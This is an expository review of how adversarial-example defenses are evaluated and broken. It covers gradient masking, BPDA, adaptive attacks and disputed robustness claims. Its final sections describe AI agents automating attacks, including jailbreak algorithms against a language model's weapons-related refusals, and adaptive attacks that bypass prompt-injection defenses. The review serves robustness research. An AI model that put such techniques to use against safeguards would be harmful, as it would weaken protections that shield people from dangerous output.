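When an attack succeeds, the defender may reply that it violated the threat model. Carlini and colleagues say researchers should attack a defense only under its stated threat model. Suppose a paper claims robustness to changes with an ℓ2 distance of at most 1.5. Someone who finds adversarial examples with an ℓ∞ distance below 0.1 has not broken the defense, but the finding is still useful because it shows that the defense may be of limited value in practice.

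A robustness claim covers a set of permitted attacks, and only an attack in that set can be a counterexample, whichever distance the attacker was trying to keep small. For example, a defense might claim robustness up to an ℓ2 distance of 1.5. In an image with 784 pixels, an attack that changes each pixel by up to 0.1 can reach an ℓ2 distance of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, which is over the limit. But if one of the resulting adversarial examples has an ℓ2 distance of 1.2, it counts against the claim.

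Three verdicts on a claim are possible:

- **False.** An attack within the stated limits lowers accuracy below the claimed level.
- **True but weak.** No known attack within the limits does so, but the limits exclude attacks that matter, or a trivial method would do as well.
- **Too vague to test.** The paper doesn't define the limits or the claimed accuracy well enough to decide whether an attack counts.

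Adversarial logit pairing failed against attacks within its stated threat model, at least for the network its designers released. Other cases are harder to judge, partly because one paper can make several claims.

### A digit classifier with a budget of 0.3

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) adversarially trained a classifier on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. They invited others to attack it within that limit. Gilmer and colleagues later defeated it by changing only the background pixels.

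Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, deliberately ignored the limit, which they called "an unrealistic constraint on the attacker". They built adversarial examples on three undefended networks and tried them on the defended one. Their attack, EAD, minimizes

c · (attack loss) + β · ‖x′ − x‖₁ + ‖x′ − x‖₂²

The ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute pixel changes, and including it favors changes to only a few pixels. With β = 0, EAD becomes Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack. These are some of the untargeted results on 1,000 digits, with distances averaged over the successful examples:

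| Attack | Success | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD, κ = 10 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.6 | 0.80 |
| EAD, κ = 30 | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.2 | 0.97 |
| Carlini and Wagner, κ = 30 | 71.3% | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.76 |
| Iterative gradient attack | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.3 | 0.80 |

All of the ℓ∞ averages are far above 0.3, so these results don't refute the claim. Sharma and Chen also report a weaker attack whose successful examples had an average ℓ∞ distance of only 0.156. It succeeded on 1.8% of the digits, which is about such a network's error rate on clean digits. That rate is unsurprising, because a gradient attack within the budget caused errors on about 9% of digits when Sharma and Chen trained a network the same way.

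Sharma and Chen did show that ℓ∞ is a poor measure of what people notice. Turning 20 pixels from black to white gives an ℓ1 distance of 20 and an ℓ∞ distance of 1. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives an ℓ1 distance of 235 but an ℓ∞ distance of only 0.3. The challenge permitted the second change and forbade the first, although Sharma and Chen found that the gradient attack left visible noise even at 0.3. Carlini and colleagues cite their paper as an example of useful work that knowingly steps outside a threat model. (Madry is a coauthor of that guide.)

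Madry and colleagues also wrote that the network "retains significant resistance" to ℓ2 attacks and has "quite good accuracy" even at an ℓ2 distance of 4.5. Sharma and Chen's results do bear on this claim, because EAD fooled the network on 94.5% of digits at an average ℓ2 distance of 4.2. Schott and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, likewise found the network highly susceptible to ℓ2 changes. The claim is too vague to refute formally, because "quite good" doesn't specify an accuracy, but it was probably wrong on any ordinary reading.

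The ℓ∞ claim has held up, but for MNIST digits it is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 undoes most changes of up to 0.3. For example, a black pixel that the attacker raises to 0.3 goes back to 0. Only pixels that start between 0.2 and 0.8 can end up different, and MNIST digits have so few of these that at most 6% of the rounded pixels change. Schott and colleagues found that the adversarially trained network did not do much better than rounding. Photographs have many intermediate pixel values, so rounding does not undo the changes in the same way for CIFAR-10, where the same training method gives more meaningful results.

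The limit of 0.3 was also somewhat arbitrary. Sharma and Chen tried to train the network with larger budgets and got an accuracy of about 11%, roughly what a network would score by giving the same answer for every image. They concluded that training worked only for budgets up to 0.3. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) reports that a network trained at 0.3 had 15% accuracy at 0.4, but that training first at 0.3 and then at 0.4 raised this to 90%.

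### MagNet and the grey-box attacker

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) restricted the attacker's knowledge instead. It protects a classifier with autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce their input. Since they learn only from clean images, they should reproduce adversarial ones less faithfully. Detectors reject an image if an autoencoder reproduces it badly. If they accept the image, another autoencoder, the reformer, reproduces it and passes the result to the classifier in its place.

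In MagNet's threat model, the attacker always has the original classifier. A white-box attacker also has the defense's parameters, while a grey-box attacker knows the defense's structure, its training data and everything else about it except the parameters. Meng and Chen acknowledged that a white-box attack defeated their reformer every time, and argued that defending against such an attacker would be very difficult. They claimed robustness to the grey-box attacker, and proposed training many autoencoders and picking one at random, as a cipher uses a random key.

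Meng and Chen tested this idea on CIFAR-10 with eight autoencoders. Adversarial examples built against one autoencoder reduced accuracy to about 0% when MagNet used the same one, but left it above 90% when MagNet used another. When MagNet picked one at random, accuracy was about 81%. This is almost exactly what we would expect if the attacker guessed, since the guess would be wrong seven times out of eight (7/8 × 92.5% ≈ 81%). Meng and Chen noted that an attacker could try to fool all the autoencoders at once, but they didn't test this. They removed the detectors for this experiment because the attack they used could handle only one network.

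Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, then attacked MagNet on its own grey-box terms:

1. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, all different from the 16 that the defender used.
2. They looked for a small change that made the classifier choose a random wrong class after each of the reformers, and that also passed every detector.
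3. They set their own detectors to reject 1% of clean images, compared with 0.1% for the real ones, so that images which passed would have some margin.
4. They submitted the results to the defender's version of MagNet.

| Dataset | Success against MagNet | Mean ℓ2 distance, no defense | Mean ℓ2 distance, MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 |

MagNet's threat model sets no perturbation budget, so attack success rates alone would prove little. The perturbation distances matter more, and MagNet raised them by only 37% and 50%. Carlini and Wagner disproved the grey-box claim without using the parameters kept secret under the threat model. Meng and Chen had warned that their own good results with MagNet might only mean that existing attacks were too weak.

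*On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (Lu et al., 2018) showed that an attacker who didn't know about the defense could also evade MagNet, using an ℓ1 attack. This was a fair test because Meng and Chen had presented MagNet as independent of how the attacker makes the examples, although they had tested it only against ℓ0 (the number of pixels changed), ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks.

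Carlini and Wagner trained copies of MagNet, which Meng and Chen's definition of a "grey-box" attacker allows. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) and *Countering Adversarial Examples* (2021) instead use the term for an attacker who has the network but is unaware of the defense. Under that definition, Carlini and Wagner's attack would fall outside a grey-box threat model, so the term could easily have caused a dispute.

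Later readers don't always learn of a published refutation. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still describes MagNet as effective in black-box and grey-box scenarios, and its entry on MagNet doesn't mention Carlini and Wagner's attack.

### White-box or oblivious at CVPR 2018

Two defenses presented at CVPR 2018, a major computer-vision conference, reported good results against "white-box" attacks by attackers who didn't know about the defense.

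Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, trained a network to clean images before classification. The training made the classifier's internal response to the cleaned image match its response to the original, instead of matching the pixels. The denoiser raised accuracy on ImageNet from 14.5% to 75.2% under attacks with a budget of 4/255. The abstract says the defense makes a classifier more robust to white-box attacks, but Liao and colleagues computed these attacks on the classifier alone, without the denoiser. A footnote says that the attacks "should be called oblivious attacks" under Carlini and Wagner's definition.

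Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, replaced about 100 randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones and removed the resulting noise. They defined a white-box attacker as one who can see the weights of the classification model, which leaves open whether the attacker knows about the defense. In their tests the attacker didn't know about it, so they called the attacks "black-box" in a table comparing their method with others.

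The "white-box" and "black-box" labels seem to cover the same test. Under the "white-box" heading, the fast gradient sign method caused errors on 80% of images, and the defense reduced this to 18.5%. The defense therefore repaired 61.5/80 = 76.9% of the errors, which is the same figure as in the "black-box" table.

Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked Pixel Deflection and a denoiser with full knowledge of both defenses and a budget of 4/255. They reduced both to 0% accuracy. An ordinary gradient attack through the whole system was enough for the denoiser, and it also forced a randomly chosen wrong class every time. Pixel Deflection has no usable gradient, so they used BPDA, which substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. They forced the chosen class on 97% of images, counting a success only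 if the randomized defense gave that class nine times out of ten.

The perturbation budget was not in dispute. Liao and colleagues had used 4/255 themselves. Prakash and colleagues had allowed a root-mean-square change of 0.02 to 0.04 in their main tests, and a limit of 4/255 per pixel keeps that change below 0.016.

The disagreement was about what the attacker knows. Athalye and Carlini argued that security against oblivious attackers is not useful, partly because many earlier defenses already have it, and that even a black-box attacker may know the defense exists. Liao and colleagues had argued that black-box robustness is more desirable because white-box attacks are less likely in practice. Their denoiser also won a 2017 competition with 107 teams, in which the organizers ran the teams' 156 attacks against every defense. This is evidence that the denoiser resists attacks written by other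 people, though probably few of those people had it in mind.

Under the rule, the claim in the denoiser paper's abstract is false if "white-box" has its usual meaning. The claim in its footnote is true but weak, and an attack that uses the denoiser's gradient can't refute it. Prakash and colleagues' defense is harder to classify because their definition doesn't specify whether the attacker knows about the defense. However, they offered the lack of a gradient as protection against attackers who "differentiate through" a defense, who must know the defense is there. BPDA refuted that part of their argument.

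### Nine defenses at ICLR 2018

Earlier that year, Athalye and colleagues had avoided most such disputes by testing each defense under the threat model its own paper claimed. They chose nine papers from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, and left out one that claimed only black-box robustness. They noted that violating the threat model often makes it easy to fool a classifier, but that a successful attack within it would show that the paper's claims were wrong.

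They report circumventing six of the nine completely and one partially. For five of the nine, the accuracy before and after their attacks was:

| Defense | Distance and budget | Earlier figure | Under their attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, which turns pixel values into strings of bits | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations by Guo and colleagues | ℓ2, smallest in the paper | Over 60% | 0% |
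| Random resizing and padding | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves images toward more probable ones | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Cascade adversarial training | ℓ∞, 0.015 | 16% | 15% |

Another defense, which randomly switches off neurons, also fell to 0% accuracy. On ImageNet, Athalye and colleagues used targeted attacks, which are harder than untargeted ones. They only partly broke Defense-GAN, which replaces each digit with the closest image that an image generator can produce. The generator can produce some adversarial examples, so a perfect version of the defense would leave them unchanged. The real version searches imperfectly, which disrupted an attack using these examples, but another attack succeeded 45% of the time.

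Two of the six complete breaks are open to question. One broke a statistical method for detecting adversarial examples. Its designers said they did not intend it as a defense, but they had argued that it was hard to evade. Athalye and colleagues evaded it with high-confidence examples made by an oblivious attacker. An attacker may use less knowledge than the threat model allows, so this result counts against the method.

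The other doubtful case is the defense by Guo and colleagues, who described their experiments as grey-box and black-box. They stressed that the attacker's lack of access to the random choices was crucial. They also told Athalye and colleagues that the defense might be stronger if the attacker didn't know exactly how it rebuilds images from patches of clean ones. The defense clearly had 0% accuracy when Athalye and colleagues tested it, but it is less clear that they tested it against the attacker Guo and colleagues meant. Even without these two cases, four complete breaks remain.

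Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims for the other two defenses. One was Madry and colleagues' adversarial training, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye's group cited Sharma and Chen's results as evidence of its limited robustness under other distance metrics, but did not call the defense broken. The other was cascade adversarial training, whose designers had claimed only 16% accuracy because they had tested it with a strong attack.

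### How narrow a threat model can be

Testing a defense under its stated threat model protects modest, honest work. The accuracy claimed for cascade adversarial training is low, but it was almost exactly right, and other researchers can build on it. If attackers could always go outside the threat model, a defender could never establish any claim, because someone could always use a larger perturbation.

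A defender can keep narrowing the threat model until no attack it allows can succeed. The claim "robust to the fast gradient sign method at 4/255" may be true and precise but worthless. Athalye and colleagues propose that a compelling threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and send queries. A threat model with an oblivious attacker doesn't meet this minimum, and neither does MagNet's grey-box threat model if it disallows queries.

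One test of a restriction is whether anything would make a real attacker obey it. A defender can cap queries but can't stop attackers from learning about a published defense. A perturbation budget is often unenforceable too, though it can still serve as a minimum standard. Another test is whether a trivial method would meet that standard, as rounding almost does for MNIST.

Carlini and colleagues suggest that if researchers claim a defense improves robustness in general, evaluators should also test it against image rotations and shifts, random noise, and common kinds of image damage. None of these would fairly test a claim limited to ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255.

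Vague claims are harder to test because the attacker has to guess what would count as a successful attack. Carlini and Wagner's paper on MagNet also covers a defense that trains on noisy images and caps the values inside the network. Its designers claimed only that it would make attacks visible to people, not that it would stop every attack. Carlini and Wagner fooled it on every image with changes about 20–30% larger than an undefended network required, and judged these changes no easier to see. Because the designers had set no threshold for "visible", no measurement could have settled a disagreement about that judgment.

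## Adaptive attacks and defenses whose claims changed

A defender and an attacker can agree on every detail of a threat model and still disagree about whether the defense meets it. An attack may fail only because it was the wrong choice, so a fair test needs an attack designed for the particular defense. When such an attack succeeds, defenders often change the defense, and their claim may change too.

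### What makes an attack adaptive

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that an attacker constructs after the defense is completely specified, using knowledge of the defense and limited only by the threat model. They compare a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on test data.

AutoAttack, the fixed sequence of attacks used by *RobustBench*, doesn't meet this definition. It follows gradients through any model an evaluator gives it, but its designers chose its steps and loss functions without seeing that model. This works well for most adversarially trained networks, whose gradients are usually informative, but it can fail elsewhere. For example, DiffPure's accuracy was about 17 points higher under AutoAttack than under an ordinary gradient attack with expectation over transformation. A fixed suite is a useful first check, but passing it doesn't show that a defense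 would survive an attack designed against that defense.

Athalye and colleagues also recommend running several attacks and keeping the most harmful result for each image. If one attack fools a classifier on images 1 to 60 out of 100, and another fools it on images 41 to 100, each attack alone leaves 40% accuracy, but an attacker who can use both reduces it to 0%.

### How gradient masking works

Rounding is a simple way to mask gradients, so that they no longer point toward nearby adversarial examples. Suppose a defense rounds each pixel to one decimal place, on a scale from 0 to 1, before the network sees the image. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that only one pixel matters and that the dog logit minus the cat logit is 10r − 5.3, where r is the rounded pixel. The pixel starts at 0.52, and the attacker may change it by 0.04:

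| Pixel | After rounding | Dog logit minus cat logit | True gradient | Approximate gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.54 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.56 | 0.6 | +0.7 | 0 | 10 |

An ordinary gradient attack never moves the pixel from 0.52, because a slight change has no effect on the rounded value. The classifier labels the image a dog at 0.56, which is within the budget, but it looks robust because the attack never reaches that value.

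Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which defeated Pixel Deflection, solves this problem. If f is the network and r the rounding step, the chain rule gives the gradient of the whole system as

J_r(x)ᵀ ∇f(r(x))

where J_r contains the derivatives of the rounding step, which are all zero here. BPDA replaces J_r with the derivatives of a smooth function g that behaves roughly like r. The simplest choice is g(x) = x, which treats rounding as if it changed nothing and gives the gradient of 10 in the last column. The attacker then brightens the pixel in two steps of 0.02 and succeeds. The prediction still uses the real rounding step, so the final image fools the real defense.

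BPDA still works on simple defenses. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested JPEG compression as protection for AI agents that view web-shop pages. Accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who didn't know about the compression and 8.3% against one who used BPDA to attack through it. The test used only 60 pages, and the 8.3% is based on the worst of three attacks on each page, so the extra attempts may explain part of the drop.

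A poor approximation can also cause an attack to miss adversarial examples, as happened in the original tests of the Barrage of Random Transforms. An evaluator therefore needs to know which parts of a defense require BPDA and which already have a usable gradient.

### Thirteen defenses with adaptive tests

Defenders began to run adaptive attacks themselves. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defenses tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To find out whether the newer tests were good enough, they chose thirteen defenses from three leading machine-learning conferences. All thirteen papers claimed white-box robustness, and each illustrated a different idea.

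Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defenses under the threat models the papers had claimed, and reduced the accuracy of most to that of a baseline model. They reported every defense they had initially selected, so they did not leave out any that withstood attack. The designers of twelve defenses acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not respond.

Many of the original papers had reused an "adaptive" attack that broke some earlier defense, without changing it to suit the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the papers. They list six themes, several of which could apply to the same defense:

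| What the stronger attack did | Defenses, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Attacked the whole defense at once, including any preprocessing | 7 |
| Targeted the one or two components that mattered most | 6 |
| Changed the objective, for example by aiming for a particular class | 6 |
| Used a loss that measures the attacker's success | 5 |
| Tried other ways to optimize the loss, including query-based attacks | 5 |
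| Used a strong attack during adversarial training | 3 |

A badly chosen loss can make an attack fail even if the attacker maximizes it perfectly. Suppose an attacker has to fool both a classifier and a detector, and maximizes the sum of two scores, the wrong class's lead over the true class and the margin by which the image passes the detector. Image A scores −1 and +5, for a total of 4. Image B scores +0.5 and +1, for a total of 1.5. The attack picks A, which the classifier still gets right, even though B would have fooled both.

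The last theme is defenses combined with adversarial training. Many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone because the attack used in training did not reliably find adversarial examples.

No single attack strategy would have worked against all thirteen defenses. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need tuning to the defense.

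The few methods that have survived such tests have limits of their own. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that adversarial training remains robust in experiments, but it lowers clean accuracy and its robustness doesn't carry over to other threat models. Randomized smoothing typically certifies robustness only within distances smaller than the changes that people fail to notice.

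### Four attacks on Sabre

Sabre, a defense by Alec Diallo and Paul Patras, filters and reconstructs an image before classification. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper for 2024.

Two results in Diallo and Patras's paper suggested a faulty test. The first was a claim of more than 60% accuracy on MNIST with a budget of 0.5 per pixel. A budget that large lets an attacker turn every image gray, so no classifier can beat the 10% expected from guessing. The second was that accuracy rose from 83% without an attack to 94% under attack. Carlini (2024) recounts in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* that Diallo and Patras said accuracy improved because the defense had removed noise. He replied that if so, submitting the image unchanged would be a stronger attack than the ones they had used.

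Sabre's original evaluation overstated its robustness because of a bug in the test code, which used BPDA to approximate the gradient of Sabre's transformation even though the true gradient was usable. When Carlini changed one line so that the attack used the true gradient, robust accuracy fell to 0% (*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, 2024).

Diallo and Patras said that their public code had been incomplete and released a revised version with a new component, which rounded values to a precision based on the attacker's budget. With a budget of 0.3, the formula rounds to whole numbers, so each pixel becomes 0 or 1. Such rounding alone undoes most changes to MNIST digits, as the last section explained. This time, the test code lacked BPDA for the rounding step, which needed it. Carlini added it, again in one line, and robust accuracy fell below the baseline.

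The paper had not described the rounding. Diallo and Patras said it was not fundamental to their method and that a conference paper had too little space for such details. Carlini thought the rounding could not be both unimportant and the reason the defense was secure. His first attack had broken Sabre unless the defense needed the rounding, in which case the paper should have described it.

After seeing the second attack, Diallo and Patras said the defense needed another change to work on CIFAR-10. Carlini asked for details six times in six weeks and approached the conference's program chairs, then published his account on May 6, 2024. A second revision in late May changed about 300 lines of code. Carlini disabled one line while computing the attack, and robust accuracy again fell to 0%. Diallo and Patras then released a third revision, which he also broke. The last version of his paper is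 dated July 1.

Diallo and Patras argued that they had not claimed robustness to future attacks and that gradient-free attacks were outside the scope of their work. Carlini answered, correctly, that a white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can. A defender who wants to exclude gradient-free attacks has to say so in the threat model, and "white-box" is then a misleading name for that threat model.

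The argument about future attacks is also weak. Athalye and colleagues had written in 2018 that a strong defense resists future attacks within its threat model as well as existing ones. A claim limited to existing attacks describes the result of one experiment and gives little information about how secure the defense is. The first attack on Sabre was the designers' own attack with the correct gradient, so it was hardly a future attack.

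### When a repaired defense is a new claim

A robustness claim is about a particular system under a particular threat model, so changing either one creates a new claim. Carlini's first change to the Sabre code is directly relevant to the original claim because it corrected the test code and left the system the same.

Incomplete public code is harder to judge. If the missing component was part of the system that produced the published figures, an attack on the public code does not refute those figures, although readers could not have known what to test. If the defender added the component later, the attack refutes the original claim and the repaired system is a new defense. One practical test is whether someone who built the defense from the paper alone would have included the component, and they would not have included Sabre's rounding step.

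The new claim also needs a new test. Athalye and colleagues say that if a defender modifies a defense after an evaluation, an adaptive attack has to account for the changes. The old attack's failure is weak evidence that the new version is robust, because the defender probably designed the repair to stop that attack. After several rounds, the defender has in effect tuned the defense on its test data. The trapdoor defense went through a similar cycle of attack, repair and new attack.

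Repairing a broken defense can still be worthwhile. Defenders who withdraw the old figures, describe the new component and invite another attack are making an honest new claim. If they keep citing the old paper as evidence for the new system, readers cannot tell which version was tested.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

In another dispute from 2024, the attackers also had to correct their claims. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, gives a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions. Classifiers attached to several of the network's layers each score the classes. A rule called CrossMax adjusts these scores so that no layer or class dominates, then combines them. In the released code, it does this by taking each class's third-highest score across the layers.

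The defense appeared to reach 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. When an attacker optimized a blank image to look like a cat to the network, the result also had features that people recognize as a cat's. This looked like independent evidence of robustness, because many robust networks behave this way and it suggested that the gradients were informative.

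Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested the original attack on a modified network in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They retrained the final layer so that every image had an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one for only 60% of the images, so it was too weak to rule out adversarial examples.

They then trained the defense with its official code and attacked 100 images from each dataset, with a budget of 8/255. AutoAttack and the ordinary gradient attack are separate tests, and each row below them adds something to the attack in the row above:

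| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Ordinary gradient attack, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Built on a copy that averages the layers' scores | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Expectation over transformation | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Different loss and more random draws | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Of the three additions to the ordinary gradient attack, replacing CrossMax with an average while building the image had the largest effect, lowering accuracy by 21 points on CIFAR-10 and 12 on CIFAR-100. CrossMax probably masks gradients because each class's score depends mainly on whichever layer ranks third, and that layer can change after a small step. The average is smoother, so the attack uses it to build the image, then submits the finished image to the full defense. Combined with a second attack, it left 10.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10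 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100.

These results refute the robustness reported for the released code. The 72% figure came from larger models trained for longer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released those models, so Zhang and colleagues could not test them directly, but the same masking would make that figure doubtful too.

An earlier version of the evaluation had a bug. The attack ran in several stages, and the code measured each stage's change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. The total change could be ten times the permitted budget, so those images were not valid evidence against the defense's claim. Fort found the bug, and Zhang and colleagues corrected their results. They now recommend saving the finished images and checking them with a separate program that runs only the original defense. This check catches an oversized change regardless of how the attack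 made it.

### AI systems that write the attacks

If breaking a defense mainly requires careful use of known techniques, an AI system might be able to do it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*, to measure this. They narrowed 612,495 papers down to 211 varied defenses with public code, and got the code from 46 papers to run. This gave them 51 implementations, since some papers had more than one. They added 24 defenses from a self-study course, with code meant to be easy to analyze.

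For each defense, the AI system can receive the paper, the code, a working version of the classifier, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It has to return altered images within the budget. An attack succeeds if it reduces the classifier's accuracy to less than half its clean accuracy. Computing time and failed attempts are unlimited.

The systems had to work in four steps: run the defense, make it differentiable, try a one-step gradient attack, and extend it to many steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed these steps for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 real defenses, respectively. Non-differentiable components were a common obstacle. In one case, the model wrote a substitute gradient that returned the sum of the input pixels, which is useless for finding adversarial examples. None of the systems broke any of the 16 defenses written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because they kept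 calling functions that didn't exist in that version.

Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported higher scores in the conference version of the paper:

| AI system | Real defenses broken | Course exercises broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Several agents combined | 37% | 87% |

The benchmark's results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. AI agents have become much better at working with unfamiliar code since these tests, so 37% is probably well below what current systems could achieve.

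An attack can "break" a defense in this benchmark without refuting the paper's claim. Suppose a defense has 90% clean accuracy. If its designers claimed 40% robust accuracy, an attack that lowers accuracy to 40% counts as a success but is consistent with the claim. If they claimed 70%, an attack that lowers accuracy to 50% refutes the claim but counts as a failure. Carlini and colleagues also caution that their versions of some defenses may be simplified or poorly tuned, so a successful attack is not conclusive evidence against the original defense.

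Other systems automate different parts of attack design. Lee, Korgialas and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, criticize existing attack suites as static and use language models to retune and blend three known attacks for each image. This adapts the attack to the image, but may or may not involve finding out how a defense works. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents invented new attack algorithms against language models, and each new algorithm went into a pool that the agents could build on. Against one open model, the best attacks succeeded on up to 80% of test requests about chemical, biological and other weapons, compared with at most 50% for existing algorithms. The paper argues that every evaluation of a defense should include at least this kind of automated search.

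Tramèr and colleagues stated that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. This remains true of a fixed program such as AutoAttack, but it looks much less certain for an AI agent that can read a defense's code, form a hypothesis about its weakness and test it.

### Harder problems with language models

Researchers now also apply adaptive attacks to language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used them in *The Attacker Moves Second* to bypass defenses against jailbreaks and against prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material the model reads.

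Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in the position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argue that adversarial problems for LLMs are harder to define, solve and evaluate than evasion of image classifiers. An image attack has a clear goal, which is to make the classifier output a wrong class, and a perturbation budget such as 8/255. The goal of a jailbreak is to produce "harmful" text, which has no formal definition. Jailbreaks also have no natural perturbation budget, because a model should not produce such text for any input. Yet without some limit, an attacker could ask the model to repeat a harmful passage and count the result as a success.

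Evaluators often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. This judge may count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, even a useless one. A defense that filters answers with a similar model can then score almost perfectly, because the filter and the judge make the same mistakes. Many leading models also run on company servers and change without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test on the same system.

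Rando and colleagues also say that human experts still find stronger jailbreaks than automated methods do, which makes worst-case robustness hard to measure. *Claudini* weakens this point somewhat, but it compares its attacks with other algorithms, not with human experts.

Rando and colleagues discuss the objection that the field has simply moved from artificial problems to real ones, which are naturally messier. They agree that demonstrating a real vulnerability can be valuable even if nobody can define the harm precisely. For scientific work, however, they recommend smaller, formally defined problems, and they want each paper to state which of the two purposes it serves. The objection offers a possible example of such a problem, jailbreaks in which the attacker may add only a prefix of fixed length.
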